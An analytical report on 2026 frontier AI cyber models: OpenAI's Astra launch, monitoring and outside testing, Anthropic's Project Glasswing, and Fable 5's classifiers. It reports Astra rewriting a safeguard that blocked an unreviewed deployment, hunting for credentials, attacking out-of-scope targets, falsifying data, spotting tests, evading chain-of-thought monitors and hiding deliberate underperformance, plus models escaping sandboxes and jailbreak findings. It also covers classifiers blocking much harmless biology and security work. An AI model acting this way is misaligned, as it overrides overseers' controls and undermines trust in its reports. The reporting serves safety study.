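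OpenAI describes the larger runs it held back as training for future versions of Astra, so the run that restarted on 28 August could have had little effect on the model OpenAI launched six days later. The two-week halt did affect Astra itself, but it is hard to tell how much it delayed the launch. OpenAI was still declining to give a release date on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

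Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause.

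### Monitoring and its cost

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it monitored every use of Astra with tools.

In the new system, detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm a false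 alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. The percentage varies a great deal between types of work, and it covers only monitored inference, not all of OpenAI's computing.

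### Internal deployment

OpenAI required Astra to pass a set of alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it freely. The company then restricted internal access for an initial period before making Astra more widely available to staff as a coding agent. It also encrypted the saved copies of the model and tightened access to them.

To predict how Astra would behave, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to other models. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior by Astra in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to deploy an emergency change that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked the change, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

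OpenAI based the misalignment monitor in the public version of Astra on the one it had used internally.

### Teaching the model to refuse

Before release, OpenAI also had to make Astra harder to misuse. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol. OpenAI generated the test prompts with attacker models instructed to find jailbreaks that worked on earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. On another test, based on ordinary chats about cybersecurity, Astra scored slightly lower than Sol on safety (0.970 versus 0.983).

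A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough protection by itself. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and these prompts were unusually strong, but the calculation shows why the public version also has classifiers and account checks, which the test left out. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI also trained a stricter mode in which Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests.

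### The launch and Daybreak Blue

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. It first gave access to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its program for cybersecurity defenders. Axios reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers using the API would get access "in the coming days".

According to OpenAI, the first organisations to receive Astra got it with the same cyber safeguards as the public version, so they could not use its strongest cyber functions. With those safeguards in place, a lead of a few days probably gave defenders little practical advantage, but it let OpenAI watch a smaller group before admitting everyone else.

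OpenAI planned to release the strongest cyber functions separately, first to a small group of alpha testers (people who try an early version) and then through Daybreak Blue, a setting with fewer refusals for authorised defensive work. Fortune (2026) described the plan as a change in OpenAI's launch strategy, with only a handful of partners getting the most advanced capabilities. Organisations can apply to Daybreak for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Individual members who want Daybreak Blue must also turn on extra account security.

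Astra completes far more defensive security requests with Daybreak Blue than with its default safeguards. Defenders build proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for these exploits with the default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which defenders attack a system with its owner's permission, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some limits remain with Daybreak Blue, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test.

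OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. They might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

### What outside testers found

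OpenAI gave several outside organisations access to Astra before launch and published summaries of their results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be, so AISI could not tell how the model would behave in a real system.

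These results are less reassuring than OpenAI's own. The company had tested whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half the runs, and Astra never did. Six days after launch, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that a lack of failures in such tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at maximum reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning identified the situation as a test in about half of the samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence either way.

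SecureBio, a nonprofit focused on biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against Sol.

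Four private red-teaming organisations searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. That search had advantages an outside attacker would lack, including access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. Even so, it shows that the four organisations' failure to find a serious jailbreak did not mean none existed.

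### The risks that remained

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often wrote less, left out incriminating details and had more control over what it wrote. In a test of whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%.

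OpenAI also told both models to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming. If a model hid its abilities this way, the next stage of a release could look safer than it was.

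Monitors that also saw the model's actions were much better at catching obvious sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text. It also stressed that Astra had evaded monitors mostly when told to, and argued that the model's better behavior justified releasing it. But that argument depends on alignment tests, so Apollo's doubts about them apply here too.

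The monitor on the public version runs alongside the model instead of approving each action in advance, so Astra can do harm before the monitor responds. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the work automatically, because OpenAI has no way to link the requests into one conversation.

### How access has widened since

OpenAI has extended access both by admitting more people and by releasing new products. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it classed as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. They use the GPT-5.6 generation's safeguards instead of Astra's stricter ones. Eligible Daybreak Blue users can also use them with fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests.

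A week later, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. They expanded what people could do with Astra less than four weeks after its launch. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists two further steps: GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity agents, on November 5, and Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, on November 9.

### Which steps OpenAI's policy required

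Some of what OpenAI did with Astra followed from its Preparedness Framework, and some was its own choice. The table is based on the main text of the framework's April 2025 version.

| Step | Status under the policy |
|---|---|
| Testing Astra for dangerous capabilities before release | Required for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally |
| Protecting Astra during development | Required for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it |
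| Halting development | Required until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Internal review of the safeguards before launch | Required |
| Publishing test results and safeguards at launch | Required, though OpenAI may redact them |
| The two-week training halt after the July incident | Discretionary |
| The public warning on 7 August | Discretionary |
| Testing by outside organisations | Discretionary; OpenAI decides when a release warrants it |
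| Admitting selected organisations first | Discretionary; vetting users is one of several safeguards OpenAI can choose |

OpenAI also chose the form of the monitoring and its cost, although the policy required adequate safeguards of some kind. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee, and does not need the agreement of anyone outside the company.

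It is hard to judge whether OpenAI met the requirement to halt development. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 policy did not specify what a Critical standard would consist of. OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, the company still described the update as a future step. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

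OpenAI could reply that it did not formally class Astra as Critical until 1 September, and that it had set and applied stricter rules by then. That is a reasonable defence, but the public has only a summary of the internal report on Astra's safeguards. Outsiders therefore largely have to trust OpenAI that its new controls met a Critical standard.

The policy also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

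### OpenAI's November account

On 18 November, OpenAI set out its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's whole path from training to deployment. It describes sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protections against misuse and misalignment for external deployment.

OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically. OpenAI can also halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, so this is a different measure from the 30-minute targets of August.

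EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use with tools, because the July incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. By October, OpenAI had further evidence of this from using its strongest models to attack its new containment system, which it described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program) and new routes to the internet.

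OpenAI has also begun to give outside testers deeper access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, announced that the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. This could ease the time pressure that limited Apollo's work on Astra.

Some of these practices may become requirements. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have to document its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

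## Did restricting Claude Mythos Preview give defenders a useful head start?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and gave access only to organisations in a program called Project Glasswing. The restriction probably helped large companies that could repair their own products quickly. It helped open-source software less, because the code is public and the maintainers are often volunteers. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

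### What Anthropic announced

In the previous few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

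Maintainers had already patched these flaws when Anthropic described them. For many other flaws, it published only a hash, a digital fingerprint of the details. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove what it had found, but attackers can't learn anything from it.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to its general skill with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find weaknesses in it. That made it hard to release the coding skill without the cybersecurity skill. Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and on 22 May it added that neither it nor any other company had yet built strong enough safeguards.

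Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

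On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools like Mythos Preview, but the program reached only about 200 organisations.

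### How capable was the model?

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

Real attacks involve many steps across many machines, so AISI also used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's prices for partners, depending on the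 mix of input and output.

The simulation was easier than a real network in important ways. It had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary computing sections. In later tests, the version that Glasswing partners had received finished that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

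Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

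Some critics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that this was partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one partners received. Both models also scored close to the maximum on some older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap.

Even people who took the model seriously disagreed about how surprising it was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that it did not break the trend, given how much time had passed and labs' renewed ability to build larger models. He still thought it had crossed a threshold that made Project Glasswing necessary. That distinction is sensible, since an ability can be predictable and still be dangerous.

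Most benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure how well a model builds exploits. An attacker also has to find a flaw to exploit, and the evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker.

### What the partners found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and that together they had found more than 10,000. (High and critical are the top two of four standard severity ratings and are unrelated to OpenAI's capability thresholds of the same names.) Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

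The total of 10,000 is hard to check. Anthropic withheld the details to protect users who had not yet installed patches, and it did not explain how the partners rated severity.

It explained much more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview first rated the severity of each flaw. Outside security firms then reproduced some of the flaws and rated them again, and maintainers could add their own ratings. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. If the same share holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws are that serious.

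Maintainers gave even lower severity ratings. In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared their ratings with Claude's in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws rated by both, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. If partners relied on the model's own ratings, their total of 10,000 is probably too high as well.

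Anthropic's "true positive rate", which had reached 94.2% by November, measures how often a reviewed bug is real. As defined in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, so maintainers may have no use for some of the reports it counts.

### Could other models have found the same flaws?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true", and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust figures it would not document. According to Epoch AI, the start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview.

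AISLE's result shows that small models understand such flaws, but not that they would have found them at a reasonable cost. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. A searcher doesn't know which of a project's thousands of files to look at, and a model that flags a bad line of code may also flag a hundred good ones. If small models can do that search too, defenders never needed to wait for access, and attackers could also find the flaws.

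Curl, a data-transfer tool that a huge number of programs use, is a better test because its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview. The model therefore had to find flaws that the others had missed. It reported five, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. However, curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and most software has many more flaws left to find.

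Published flaws also rose sharply. Epoch AI counted records for 21 notable organisations in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard public catalogue of software flaws). Records rated high or critical exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. Epoch AI warned that the rise does not show how much better the new model was, because the partners were suddenly spending far more on the search. With the same money, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The same doubt applies to Mozilla's tenfold increase unless Mozilla searched equally hard both times.

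Anthropic conceded that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. This could save defenders a great deal of work, because Mythos Preview can often confirm a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it, so people spend less time investigating false alarms.

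### Why patching fell behind

Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source findings on a public dashboard. The table combines the November figures with earlier ones recorded by Garrity and in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The figures cover flaws of every severity, including some that other Claude models found, but exclude those that partners found in their own products.

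| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Patched, as a share of those reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | 26,153 | No comparable figure | 421 | n/a |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

At first, maintainers patched a somewhat larger share of the serious flaws. By 22 May, they had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported.

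A model can find a possible flaw in minutes, but the remaining steps need people. A security firm reproduces the flaw and rates it. Someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The maintainer then has to understand the problem, design a patch that breaks nothing else, and release it. Users still have to install the patch. Many maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. High- and critical-severity bugs took an average of two weeks to patch.

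In May, Anthropic could reasonably reply that it was too early to judge. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of that time was left. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches because maintainers had released them without an announcement.

The first explanation was less convincing by November, when the 90 days had passed for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that first batch of 1,596 reports, about 60% of the batch would have remained unpatched. Some of those reports were duplicates or false alarms that needed no patch, so the true backlog was smaller, but waiting for a deadline clearly did not fully explain it.

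Reviewing the findings was a bottleneck too. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It launched OSS Scanner, a tool that lets maintainers request a scan of their own project and check the results themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

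This moved the bottleneck without removing it. Of the 34 reports about curl that Stenberg had gone through by early November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, six described low-severity ones, and nine were still awaiting a verdict, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl is again an unusually hard case, but an expert still had to examine the false alarms.

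VulnCheck counted 217 fixes, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. It took its figure from Anthropic's separate ledger of individual findings, which Anthropic rarely updates. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected that Anthropic was not checking the ledger carefully. The ledger's total is probably too low, since VulnCheck's own search turned up 442 CVE records for flaws that Anthropic had found. On either count, Anthropic was finding flaws far faster than maintainers were fixing them.

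### The unauthorised access

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter and on documents it had viewed.

Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It had detected no breach beyond an outside vendor's systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access. *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (Tech Brew, 2026) pointed out that these users got access before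 CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency.

The reports describe people using the model on a server, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But the group had access for two weeks, and Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring may not have detected them.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access. Lindner also claimed that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was that hobbyists had got in. The hobbyists' success does show that the barrier was weaker than Anthropic intended. It also shows that each partner added to the program, while able to fix more software, gives outsiders another possible way in.

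### How long did the lead last?

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that those companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI, the nearest rival, caught up sooner. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, five months after Project Glasswing began and three months after Anthropic's forecast. Astra broke into hardened software and scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had been the strongest model in May, though contamination may have inflated Astra's score.

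GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began releasing in late June, may already have come close to matching Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on Irregular's long attack exercises. Sol later completed 6 of the 10 exercises. These results can't show whether Sol had caught up, because one is a share of runs and the other is a count of exercises.

Epoch AI's index gives a similar estimate. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in April, an average frontier model would match it in November. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead of the trend, so if OpenAI kept that advantage, it would match Mythos Preview in August. OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August. The dates agree partly by luck, because Epoch AI's confidence intervals are wide, but the lead over OpenAI was probably 3 to 5 months.

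Anthropic's forecast could still prove right as worded, because it was about "many" companies rather than one rival. Defenders' head start over attackers also differed from Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because Astra's safeguards kept attackers from getting its full capability on launch day. Anthropic had released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June, also with safeguards. Mythos-class ability was therefore entirely unavailable to the public for only about nine weeks, and attackers' access after that depended on how well the safeguards worked.

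### What the restriction changed

Project Glasswing paid for a great deal of scanning, reported flaws to maintainers and brought large companies together to share methods. Anthropic could have done each of these things separately, and none required keeping Mythos Preview from the public. The restriction's only additional effect was to stop attackers from using the model while the defenders worked.

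The head start was most useful where it was hard to turn a flaw into an attack, because Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits. It was also most useful to organisations that could act quickly. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox flaws within weeks, and Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual. These companies write their own code, employ their own security staff and can send updates to their users, so even nine weeks was useful to them.

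Open-source projects moved more slowly. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 more of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, while the number of unpatched reports grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. They patched very roughly 3% to 4% of the outstanding reports each month. In the invented Heron example, waiting was no longer worthwhile when defenders fixed only 5% of the remaining flaws a month. The comparison is crude, because the reports include false alarms and maintainers presumably fix the worst flaws first. But it suggests that a longer restriction would have helped these projects little unless someone had also paid for more people to review and patch.

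Some of the fixes would have come without Mythos Preview. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also noted that AISLE had discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Companies were also fixing flaws with public models. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for companies, its customers used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws by then. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to the companies fixing their own code, which meant they did not have to go through volunteers.

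It is much harder to say what attackers would have done with an unrestricted Mythos Preview. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. But the number would also be low if the restriction had worked and defenders had patched first. No cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, but this is limited evidence that a broad release of Mythos Preview would have been survivable, because GPT-5.5 was considerably worse at building exploits. Epoch AI expected that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

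Anthropic has since changed what it offers defenders. In June it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. By August it was offering companies the results of code scans by the successor model, Claude Mythos 5, without direct access to the model, and had committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Sharing only the results gives outsiders fewer ways to misuse the model, but someone still has to write and install the patches.

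## How can one model be offered to the public and to vetted users under different safeguards?

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with safety classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 went to the defenders in Project Glasswing, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Mythos Preview had cost two and a half times as much.

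In April, Anthropic had kept a whole model from the public because of what it could do in one field. The new design let everyone use the model for most work but limited dangerous uses to vetted people. But the classifiers could not reliably tell dangerous work from harmless work, so they blocked many biologists and security professionals from using the public model for their jobs.

### What happens to a request

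Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 and the answer as the model writes it. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic worried that a developer could use distillation to make a near-frontier model and release it without safeguards.

Fable 5 answers unless a classifier fires, in which case Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 when no classifier fires. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anyone could already use Opus 4.8 directly, so an attacker gains nothing new from the fallback.

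In Claude's own apps, the user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Changing back may not help, because the text that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation. Text the user never typed can also trigger the classifiers, because they check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and its memory of earlier chats.

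Other companies' software gets no fallback through the API unless its developer has set one up. Without it, a flagged request simply stops.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models, and at first it did not tell users about those limits. After a backlash, it made them visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit is harder for an attacker to study, but an honest researcher can't tell whether it has affected an answer.

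Another safeguard works after the conversation has ended. Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The stored records let the company look for attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless, and help it find false alarms. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data, would log all human access to it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, advice for business customers, warned that data kept for safety monitoring might also become visible to governments.

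Anthropic later softened this rule. When it released the next version, Fable 5.1, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which business customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that, by default, the customer does any human review, not Anthropic. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention. This protects their privacy better but leaves Anthropic's staff with fewer conversations to study.

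### Why the classifiers block harmless requests on purpose

Many requests are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. For example, a request to find weaknesses in a program could come from its owner or a thief. Classifiers also make mistakes, so one set to block only harmful requests would miss some of them. Anthropic therefore adds a "safety margin" by having the classifier also block requests that are probably harmless (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

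A week before launching Fable 5, Anthropic still lacked strong enough safeguards and said that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. It then called the model's safeguards robust enough for a general release. The margin may explain this apparent contradiction, because Anthropic had largely given up precision to make the safeguards strong enough.

Anthropic accepted the least precise safeguards in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Good and bad uses are especially hard to separate in this field. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

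The models had also become more capable. Anthropic tested whether they could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used to carry gene therapies. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

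### The arithmetic of false alarms

Malicious requests are so rare that nearly all of even a good classifier's flags are false alarms. In an invented example, 100 of a million sessions with a model are malicious. The classifier catches 95 of them, misses five, and wrongly flags 5% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or 49,995. It therefore flags 50,090 sessions in total, of which about one in 527 is malicious.

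| Share of harmless sessions flagged | False alarms | Malicious sessions caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 95 | 1 in 527 |
| 2% | 19,998 | 95 | 1 in 212 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 1 in 12 |

Catching more attackers barely changes the last column. Even if the classifier caught all 100 attackers, only one flag in 501 would be correct. To make the flags more reliable, the lab has to reduce false alarms.

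A wider safety margin makes the flags even less reliable. If it catches 99 malicious sessions instead of 95 but flags 8% of harmless sessions instead of 5%, the lab gets about 30,000 more false alarms, or 7,500 for each extra malicious session caught. No lab would accept that many false alarms to stop spam, but one might accept them to stop a biological weapon.

Users lose less from a false alarm when the lab uses fallback instead of refusing. Suppose an answer from the strong model is worth 10 units to a user, an answer from the weaker one is worth 8, and a refusal is worth nothing. Users lose about 500,000 units if the lab refuses all 49,995 harmless sessions, but only about 100,000 if it sends those sessions to the weaker model. A lab that uses fallback can therefore tolerate five times as many false alarms for the same total loss.

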